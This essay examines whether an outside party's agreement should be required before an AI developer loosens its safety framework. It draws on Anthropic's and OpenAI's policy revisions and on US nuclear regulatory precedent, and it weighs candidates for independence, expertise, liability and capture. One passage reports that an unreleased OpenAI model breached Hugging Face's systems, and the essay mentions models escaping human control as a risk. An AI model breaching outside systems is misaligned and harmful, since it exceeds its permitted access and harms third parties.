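# Choosing an Outside Party Whose Agreement Is Needed to Loosen an AI Safety Framework

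## Who can weaken a safety framework today, and what outside agreement would add

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which capabilities of its models it considers dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. These frameworks cover the most serious risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

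Each developer writes its own framework and can revise it. Many revisions are harmless or make the framework stricter. A loosening is a revision that lowers a safeguard, raises the threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous, narrows what the framework covers, or turns a commitment into a goal. Under one proposed remedy, called concurrence, a loosening would take effect only after a body outside the company's management and board agreed to it. The value of concurrence depends on who can approve a loosening now and how they have used that power.

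### What a framework contains and why developers revise it

Most of a framework consists of thresholds paired with safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is reached when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic pairs it with classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during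 development. Both documents also specify who tests the models, who reads the results and who makes the final decision.

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, because they write rules for models that do not exist yet and use tests that go out of date within months. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the changes it logs look like ordinary fixes. In October 2024 the company moved from a three-month to a six-month testing interval, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It has defined its current threshold for AI that automates AI research three times this year, in February, April and July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

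Other revisions have more to do with competition. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 update allowed the release of even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the text sets further conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released such a system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The same update removed political persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. Experts disagreed about the changes, and several praised the company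 for publishing the document voluntarily.

### Four roles for an outsider

An outsider can have one of four levels of say over a revision. With notification, the company only has to tell the outsider about the change, perhaps after making it. With consultation, the company has to ask for the outsider's opinion first but may disregard it. A reviewer goes further by studying the evidence, often in confidence, and publishing a judgement, so a company that goes ahead despite a bad review damages its reputation. Only concurrence stops the company from deciding alone, because the revision can't take effect until the outsider agrees.

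Review differs from concurrence because a company can give reviewers deep access and let them criticise it publicly without needing their agreement. For example, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports assessing its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it gives outside reviewers a nearly unredacted report and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise the company freely as long as they keep confidential details private, but they cannot block anything. They also review the risk of particular models, and a change to the policy itself does not require a review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but this does not assess the content of the rules either.

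### Who decides now

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect directors. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance warning.

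The trust has stronger powers elsewhere in the same document. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely on the grounds that rivals' systems already pose the same risks, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust must also approve the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic could have required joint approval for amendments too, but it did not. As the policy is worded, the board could therefore remove the trust's approval powers after only consulting it.

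OpenAI keeps the decision closer to management. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they pick, then decides. OpenAI says leadership can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

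OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. Under this framework, the company's lawyers oversee updates, and staff present material updates "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Oversight falls short of approval, and both bodies belong to the OpenAI group anyway.

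These clauses matter in practice now. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model as Critical for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would update the framework before reaching that level, and a rewrite after a security breach may well make the rules stricter. But the most demanding part of the framework began to apply while OpenAI was rewriting it, and the 2025 procedure did not require any outsider to agree to the new version.

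### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework. But no official has to approve a change, so a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can amend it and explain why afterwards.

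The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the bloc's AI Act. Companies that sign it give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, access to their frameworks and to each update within five business days of confirming it. Like the California statute, the Code requires notification of a revision but doesn't let anyone block it. The Commission has separate powers under the Act to demand safeguards or have a model withdrawn from the EU market, which might make a company more hesitant to loosen its framework. But those powers apply to models and breaches of the Act, not to framework revisions themselves.

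Companies have begun to put their legal compliance in documents separate from their safety frameworks. Anthropic handles statutory duties outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Where the two kinds of document differ, the legal duty to justify changes may not cover the more ambitious commitments. A concurrence clause should therefore name the documents it applies to.

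### The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, is the main example of a loosening. Earlier versions required stronger sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as models became more capable. If Anthropic could not put the next set in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

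The rewrite removed the pause commitment. Anthropic had required future models to be protected against theft of their weights by state-level attackers, but now only recommends this to the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that the company previously had two thresholds for AI research, the lower one being a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It kept only the higher threshold, and dropped a promise tied to the lower one to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the framework. Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards it already had in place, and it promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. The rewrite therefore loosened only what the company would have to do later, when its models became more dangerous.

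In exchange, Anthropic discloses more. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company publishes the Risk Reports, which also cover the riskier models that it uses only internally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and publicly grades itself against them, though the goals are "not hard commitments". It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and no more costly to adopt.

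Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, tests had turned out too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels in a way that made them easy to comply with, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

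Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier helped develop the idea of such policies, defended it at length on the day of its release. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old policy did some good. Without it, he says, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons as it did, because that work needed many busy teams to cooperate. But he argues that the requirements for later levels were so far out of reach that staff could not plan towards them. They also put the company's risk assessments under "an enormous amount of pressure", since an honest finding that a model had crossed a line could have forced Anthropic to stop. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he did not want to rely on that continuing.

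Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked the rewrite at first but then changed their minds. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they would rather the company admit that than make a promise it would not keep. They remain worried that other companies will copy the retreat without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

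The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepts that a company that is not going to keep a promise should admit it early, but holds that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

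An outside party with a veto might well have agreed to the change. Even Habryka, a severe critic, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. An outside party would more likely have altered the timing and terms of the change than blocked it. By Thomas's account, staff could follow early discussion of a regime like the new one from January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. In the meantime, Anthropic published two revisions that kept the pause commitment. An outside party could also have asked for something in return. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Karnofsky says the threshold for compulsory outside review would ideally have been lower, and partly blames lack of time. It seems that a determined outside party could have won such concessions.

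### The case for concurrence

A safety commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when the company has the most reason to withdraw it. If the company can withdraw it alone, outsiders can learn little from the commitment beyond what the company currently intends. Mowshowitz draws this conclusion about version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, and wants the company to say "intending" instead of "committed". This applies even to honest companies, because under pressure they can sincerely persuade themselves that the rule was a mistake.

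Companies already face some restraint, because breaking a public promise brings bad press and angers employees. Karnofsky, who began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, says the year of effort it took shows that the company could hardly "revise anytime". That is a fair point, but the obstacles were mostly internal, so outsiders could not see them or rely on them, and the obstacles did not stop the rewrite in the end. Mowshowitz adds that public anger was always what enforced the promises, and that Anthropic's defenders now cite that anger as a reason to promise less.

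Requiring outside agreement would also help with the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for retreating, which is that developers hesitate to hold back when they doubt that others will. In Version 3.4, Anthropic promises to match competitors' overall risk reduction if there is strong evidence that all frontier developers have the danger under control. Such evidence would be more useful if a rival's board could not vote to abandon its safeguards the following week. A single adopter would see little of this benefit, because it depends on several developers accepting the same constraint.

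### The case against, and what a narrower rule would answer

The most practical objection is that frameworks contain mistakes, and an outside veto could keep a mistake in force. Karnofsky writes that any rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if they did not. Staff who must follow a bad rule may comply with its wording and neglect its purpose, or come to resent safety work in general.

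A second objection is that companies will promise less if they cannot loosen their commitments later. Karnofsky writes that he would have pressed for a far less ambitious first policy had he expected later changes to meet so much resistance. This drawback is real but perhaps smaller than it sounds, because a modest promise that holds may protect the public better than an ambitious one that lapses when it starts to constrain the company. The pause commitment lapsed before it had stopped anything. By Karnofsky's account, though, the ambitious promise did push Anthropic to build safeguards it would otherwise have put off, and a company that promises only what it is sure it can deliver would lose some of that pressure.

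The third objection is that a developer that needs permission to loosen its framework could fall behind rivals that need none, and the least careful companies would then set the pace. Anthropic makes this argument against unilateral commitments in general, and it applies fully to a commitment that the company cannot undo. A developer could partly answer the objection by writing the exception in advance, as OpenAI did with its conditions for responding to a less careful rival, and having the outside party check whether the conditions hold. But Karnofsky warns that it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, and sometimes even what their models can do. An outside party would have the same difficulty unless it also had access to the rivals.

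Karnofsky is wary even of outside reviewers whose only power is to publish their findings, because if a reviewer treats a company unreasonably, the company can hardly argue about secret details in public. This lack of recourse matters more when the outside party has a veto.

Supporters of concurrence can reply that only loosenings would need agreement. The company could still immediately tighten its rules, correct unclear wording, or add a new category of risk. This answers much of the first objection. For example, Anthropic would not have needed anyone's agreement to give its trust the power to request outside reviews in April 2026. Requiring agreement only for loosenings also fits Karnofsky's own wish for "some friction" and for a world in which it is hard "to change good policies for bad reasons".

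Some repairs, however, also loosen the framework, as the longer testing interval of 2024 did. In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the relevant dangers did not call for it. The company may have been right both times, but under the narrower rule it would still have had to wait for the outside party's answer. The length of the wait would have depended on that party's speed and competence, and on which changes counted as small under the rule.

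The narrower rule does not resolve the objection about competition, and it may strengthen the one about timid promises. If a company can tighten its framework freely but needs consent to loosen it again, any stricter safeguard it tries could become permanent, so a prudent company will try fewer. Anthropic is already cautious in this way about outside review. It has been running pilots, but it made the reviews compulsory only at a very high capability level, partly because it feared being bound to them when no suitable reviewer was available.

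The rule also does not relieve the pressure on risk assessment that Karnofsky describes. A developer that cannot get a threshold raised can keep the existing text and conclude that its model falls just below the threshold. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that developers have considerable room to reach that conclusion, even in good faith. An outside party that sees only the proposed wording would miss this, so it also needs access to the test results.

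## Deciding which revisions need outside agreement

A concurrence clause has to define "loosening" clearly enough that the company and the outside party will usually agree on which revisions need consent. The definition also affects which outside party is suitable. A part-time panel could handle two or three big changes a year, but a body that rules on every new definition of a dangerous capability needs specialists on call.

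### A test for a loosening

A revision is a loosening if, in at least one foreseeable situation, the new text would let the company do something the old text ruled out or skip something the old text required. This is true even if the revision is stricter everywhere else.

| Part of the framework | The revision is a loosening if |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | a model that counted as dangerous under the old text would not count under the new one |
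| Safeguards | the company may weaken a protection, defend against fewer kinds of attacker, or treat a requirement as a goal |
| Scope | a risk, model or use that the old text covered falls outside the new one |
| Timing | the company may test, report or install a safeguard later or less often |
| Disclosure | fewer people see the evidence, or they see less of it |
| Who decides | fewer people, or people closer to management, have to approve a decision |

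The last three rows are easy to overlook because a company can change timing, disclosure or decision-making without changing any threshold or safeguard. But a company that tests half as often may discover a dangerous capability months late. The last row also has to cover the concurrence clause itself. Otherwise the company could delete that clause and then loosen everything else without outside agreement.

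If the old text is ambiguous, the comparison should use its stricter reading. Otherwise, the company could loosen a rule by "clarifying" it. The company's reasons for a revision don't matter at this stage, because the outside party will consider whether a loosening is wise when it decides whether to agree.

### The nuclear precedent

US nuclear regulation has long used a similar test. Operators of nuclear plants keep written plans for quality assurance, security and emergencies. Under section 50.54 of the federal nuclear rules (eCFR), an operator may change these plans on its own unless the change weakens them, in which case the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve it first.

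The wording differs from plan to plan. The operator needs approval for changes that "reduce the commitments" in its quality assurance programme or would "decrease the effectiveness" of its security plan. The rule defines an emergency plan as less effective if a change reduces the operator's "capability to perform an emergency planning function". The eCFR text of Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for reactors, also uses the term "reduction in effectiveness".

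Before an operator changes an emergency plan without the NRC's agreement, it must carry out and keep an analysis "demonstrating that the changes do not reduce the effectiveness of the plan". It must send the NRC a report with a summary of the analysis within 30 days after the change takes effect. For a security plan, it has two months to report the change. It must keep records of both kinds of change for three years.

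A nuclear plant operator that wants to reduce a quality commitment sends the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a letter describing the change, the reason for it, and why the operator believes the programme still meets the required criteria. If the NRC does not reply within 60 days, the change counts as accepted. Weakening a security or emergency plan requires an amendment to the operating licence, and Section 50.54 sets no such deadline for that. An AI company would probably ask for a deadline too. But if a missed deadline counts as agreement, an overworked outside party will approve loosenings it has not read.

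The rules also compare changes with different baselines. For quality assurance, the baseline is the programme the NRC last accepted. On that wording, an operator that voluntarily adds a check could drop it later without asking. An emergency plan includes any changes the operator has made alone, so dropping a voluntary improvement could count as a reduction. The quality-assurance baseline would suit AI frameworks better in one respect, because a company could try out a stricter safeguard without having to keep it. But outsiders may come to rely on the safeguard in the meantime, so the company should say from the start that it is a trial.

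Section 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the eCFR covers changes to the plant and its procedures, and is less strict. It lists eight kinds of change that need approval, four of which involve "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. The others include creating the possibility of a new type of accident and departing from an established method of safety analysis. Operators must justify in writing each decision that a change does not need approval.

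A similar allowance for minimal increases would spare an AI developer's outside party many trivial referrals. But nuclear operators can compare a change with a detailed accident analysis already on file, and AI developers have no analysis as settled as that. Anthropic's biology tests could not even establish whether the risk was high or low. The developer and the outside party would struggle to agree on whether an increase was minimal.

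It would be easier to list the changes that are exempt, as the NRC did for quality programmes. In 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to let operators make a broader range of changes without its approval (NRC, 1999). The NRC responded by listing six kinds of change that would not count as reductions, effective April 1999. Operators may, for example, use generic job titles, remove duplicated text or adopt a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved. They may also reorganise their staff, provided that the people responsible for quality keep "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". An AI framework could exempt similar changes.

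### Applying the test to real revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides several test cases. On 14 May 2025, about a week before first applying its ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic narrowed their security standard in what it called "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to defend against. The new text excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

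Under the test, the change is a loosening, because Anthropic may now defend against fewer kinds of attacker. Anthropic argues that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. If that is right, the standard is no less effective against the dangers it was meant for, and the change could count as neutral under the nuclear rule for emergency plans. It would still count as a reduction under the nuclear rule for quality assurance, because Anthropic had promised more before.

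The quality-assurance approach is better for sorting revisions. To show that a loosening does not reduce effectiveness, the company has to judge whether it is safe, which is the outside party's job.

The May 2026 change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify. Anthropic says only that the new version will "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to making such weapons. That means a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

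The threshold that Anthropic adopted in March 2025, before its later rewrite of the policy, concerned models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. A model could give such a programme a lot of help without being able to replace a top specialist, so the 2026 threshold is higher in that respect. But it covers teams with far fewer resources than a state. Biosecurity experts might reasonably disagree about whether the new wording is stricter or laxer. Under the test, Anthropic would have to refer the change unless it could show that every model that crossed the previous threshold would also cross the new one.

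In July 2026 Anthropic changed who sees its full Risk Reports. All staff with regular clearance could previously read them without redactions, but now the company promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The change loosens disclosure, although an outside party might approve it in a day. The policy relies on employees who have read the full report to speak up if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer employees can now do that. A security specialist could also fairly call the change a tightening, because fewer people can leak the secrets.

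OpenAI's removal of political persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 is a simpler case, because it narrowed the framework's scope. The company might reply that other policies can deal with persuasion. That could be a good reason for the outside party to agree, but the framework still covers less than before. Google DeepMind widened the scope of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the test, it could have made that change immediately, without outside agreement.

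### Hard cases

Many updates contain both stricter and looser rules. One of the five changes in the July 2026 update to Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose publicly when it redacts a Risk Report, which is stricter. Another allows a report to describe the state of affairs up to 30 days before publication, which is slightly looser. A company should list such changes separately and put the stricter ones into effect at once. Otherwise, it could withhold them to pressure the outside party into accepting the whole package. The outside party may still weigh all the changes together when deciding whether to agree to the looser ones.

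A company can also loosen its framework by changing how it interprets or applies the text, without amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although one reading of the policy would have required an amendment first. Anthropic believed the new tests were stronger, and they may well have been. But an outside party that sees only amendments would not have heard about the replacement.

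The company should keep a written record of how it interprets the framework and treat any more lenient reading as a revision. It could still decide on its own that a new model falls below a threshold, as long as it reads the threshold the same way as before. If the model would have crossed the threshold under the earlier reading, the company has changed the rule and needs the outside party's consent.

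Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, as first published in February 2026, could have meant either a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. It points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a model would probably reach the chosen threshold later than the other one. Since the test uses the stricter reading of ambiguous text, this clarification would need outside agreement.

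New testing methods can be better in one way and weaker in another, which makes it hard to decide whether adopting them needs outside agreement. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was more demanding, since a model could no longer pass just because the listed tests had missed something. But the company also dropped some fixed requirements, including a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and the thresholds. It said the science was not good enough to support a precise figure.

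Section 50.59 of the US nuclear regulations has a workable rule for changes to methods of analysis. A plant operator may alter part of an established method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", but it needs approval to switch to a different method unless the NRC has already approved that method for the purpose. An AI company could apply a similar rule by running the old and new tests on the same models. If the new tests never give a less worrying result, the company can adopt them without outside agreement. This comparison won't always be possible, since the old tests may no longer tell strong models apart.

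In July 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing its own rule so that operators could change some methods without approval if they use a model-validation process the NRC has already approved. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, from Power Magazine, explains that the current rules can require a licence amendment simply because a better tool departs from the method on file. Approving the process once makes even more sense for AI tests, which go out of date much faster than reactor analyses. The outside party would have to check periodically that the company was following the process.

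The proposal also shows that a regulator can come under pressure to move the line between changes that need approval and those that don't. It followed an executive order for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, and the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). Some of that conservatism may be unnecessary. But if an AI company and its outside party can agree to redraw the line, they should at least have to do it in public.

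### Who classifies a revision

The company could classify its own revisions. It understands them best and can act fastest, but it has a motive to call a loosening minor. Its descriptions can also be unreliable even when it acts in good faith. For example, Anthropic said on its website that neither of its two main changes in April 2026 significantly altered the substance of the policy. Its changelog described the same update as mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold.

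Having the outside party classify every change would remove that motive, but it would also delay harmless corrections and improvements. Nuclear regulation takes a middle course, with operators classifying their own changes and inspectors checking a sample. The NRC's inspection procedure, *Emergency Action Level and Emergency Plan Changes* (2026), requires one sample every two years and budgets 10 to 12 hours for it. NRC guidance recommends that operators confer with the agency before making certain changes to their emergency plans.

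Inspections do catch mistakes. In one case, the NRC found that two changes an operator had evaluated under section 50.59 needed the agency's approval before they took effect. The NRC considered the finding more than minor for that reason, but still put the violation at Severity Level IV, the lowest of its four levels. An operator that makes such a mistake has to answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas an AI company whose outside party has only a contract might face nothing worse than a letter of complaint.

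A check every two years would also be far too slow for AI. Anthropic's changelog describes 14 changes in the four updates between April and July 2026. An outside party could check all of them instead of a sample. Even at 12 hours each, that would take 168 hours, about a month's work for one person.

It is therefore best for the company to classify each change and for the outside party to check every classification. The company would send its written reasoning for any change it considers neutral perhaps ten working days before the change takes effect, and could report changes that tighten the framework afterwards. If the two disagree, the outside party's classification has to prevail, or the company could avoid the veto by mislabelling a loosening. In return, the company would need some protection, such as an arbitrator, named in advance, who rules only on whether a change is a loosening.

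There should also be an exception for emergencies. Section 50.54 allows a company running a nuclear plant to depart from its licence when it must act immediately to protect the public and has no adequate alternative within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. An AI company could have a similar power to suspend a safeguard that was itself causing danger, but not one that was only losing it customers.

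On this test, Anthropic would have had to refer at least five of the 14 changes, and perhaps eight, depending on the exact wording of three of them. Three of the five redefine a capability threshold, two for AI research and one for chemical and biological weapons. To judge those, the outside party would need people who understand the science and can interpret the company's test results.

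## Four tests for a candidate: independence, expertise, liability exposure and capture risk

An outside party that understands the science can still give the wrong answer because it fears losing the company's business or has nothing to lose if a loosening ends in disaster. Whoever chooses the party should therefore test each candidate's independence, expertise, liability exposure (what it would lose by deciding wrongly) and capture risk (how likely it is to start siding with the company over time).

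### Independence

A party is independent if the company does not control its appointment, pay, information or future work. Most of the evidence is in documents such as the terms of appointment and dismissal, the party's accounts, its access agreement with the company, and a list of where its former staff now work. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting on AI evaluations. The template covers several of these points, including how the evaluator was selected and paid, its conflicts of interest, and the access and computing power it had. A candidate could fill in the same items before its appointment.

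Protection from dismissal matters more for a party with a veto than for a reviewer, because a company that can replace the party after a refusal can keep looking until someone agrees. A fixed term would help, as would a ban on dismissing the party while a request is pending.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings. It adds that this is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the client. Other industries typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, all paying the same, would need seven of them to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit because there are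 so few frontier developers.

Control over information is easier to miss. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and asked who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access behind each one. They counted an evaluator as fully in control only if a provider could not withdraw these resources at will. A philanthropic grant met that standard, but free credits from a provider met it only in part. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources were never more than partially independent. These projects were often short of money, which a well-funded American or European body would not be. But an outside party would have the same problem if it saw test results only when the company chose to share them, even if the company paid it nothing.

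### Expertise

The party has to be able to judge three kinds of evidence: tests for dangerous capabilities, protections against theft and misuse, and the company's written argument that its safeguards are good enough. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance at a minimum, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hire subcontractors to fill the gaps but take responsibility for the whole audit. An outside party could do the same, as long as its own members know enough to notice when a specialist is wrong.

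A list of past evaluations is weak evidence of expertise. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Its staff co-authored the resulting report. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, and they point out that its role does not show whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone.

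The company should give the candidate a trial, which could use an old revision such as Anthropic's May 2026 change to the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The candidate would receive the evidence available at the time and have to deliver a reasoned decision by a deadline. It should also rerun at least one of the tests behind the revision, because it can't discover that a test was badly designed if it can only read the results.

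### Liability exposure

Liability exposure is the legal or financial loss the party risks by wrongly agreeing or refusing. It may lose a client if it refuses, or face a lawsuit if it agrees and people are hurt. Some overseers have risked little by being too lenient. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives the example of credit rating agencies, which were deliberately shielded from liability for errors in their ratings.

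In the United States, the general law on people who check safety for others comes from section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, and they carry weight because courts adopt them. Under section 324A, someone who takes on a service for another person, paid or unpaid, can be liable to a stranger if they should have recognised the service as necessary for the stranger's protection, performed it carelessly, and thereby caused physical harm. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), the California Supreme Court explained that the injured person must also show one of the following:

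- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the checker had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person
- the client or the injured person relied on the checker, and the harm resulted from that reliance.

Courts have applied this rule to insurers and to a safety consultant. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable for injuries caused by its careless performance of a free service. The Georgia Supreme Court adopted section 324A in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), another case against an insurer. In 2018 the California Court of Appeal held, according to the law firm Severson, that a safety consultant hired by an employer can owe a duty to the workers even if it has not fully taken over the employer's safety obligations. The American Law Institute had by then replaced this part of the Restatement, according to *Reshaping the Traditional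 Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011), but California's courts were still using the older text.

The California decision in *Artiglio* shows a limit of the rule. Women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicones for the company that later made the implants. The court ruled for Dow Chemical because the risk to these women was not foreseeable when Dow did the research. The outside party would find that defence harder to use, since a safety framework names the harms it is meant to prevent.

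*Paz v. State of California* (2000) concerned a motorcyclist who crashed at a junction where a developer's contractors had almost finished installing traffic lights. The California Supreme Court held that the developer and its engineers were not liable, because they had only failed to reduce a danger that already existed. By the same reasoning, an outside party would probably not be liable for failing to demand a new safeguard. But if it carelessly agrees to let the company remove an existing one, an injured person could argue that it increased the risk, or that the company relied on its judgement. The party might reply that the company made the change and that someone else, such as a terrorist, did the harm. It is uncertain how a court would decide.

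Section 324A also covers only physical harm to people or property, so a cyberattack that emptied bank accounts would probably fall outside it. And the checker must have undertaken the specific task it performed badly. A party whose written mandate is to decide whether a loosening is safe therefore has more exposure than one that only confirms the company followed its procedures. Anyone judging a candidate should read that mandate, the candidate's insurance policy, and any promise by the company to pay the candidate's legal costs and damages, since such a promise could remove most of the exposure.

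### Capture risk

A party may pass the first three tests when it is appointed and fail them five years later. Capture is the drift of an overseer towards serving the interests of those it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries want to use the state's power to keep out competitors and fix prices, while voters find that taking part in each decision takes too much time and effort. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business and had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

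Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars who followed Stigler have diagnosed capture too readily. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so an industry's gain does not prove that it captured the regulator. To diagnose capture, they require a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intentionally caused at least part of the shift.

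That standard is sensible for accusing an agency but too demanding for choosing an outside party. The choice comes before there is any record to examine, and unintended drift could do just as much damage. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between strong and weak capture is more useful. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. A weakly captured outside party might still stop the worst loosenings, and so be better than none, unless its approval reassures people who would otherwise have objected.

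Money is the most obvious route to capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator funded by fees, seemed to attract banks by promising lax regulation. To see whether an outside party is moving in this direction, one would look at how much of its income comes from the companies it oversees and whether that share is growing.

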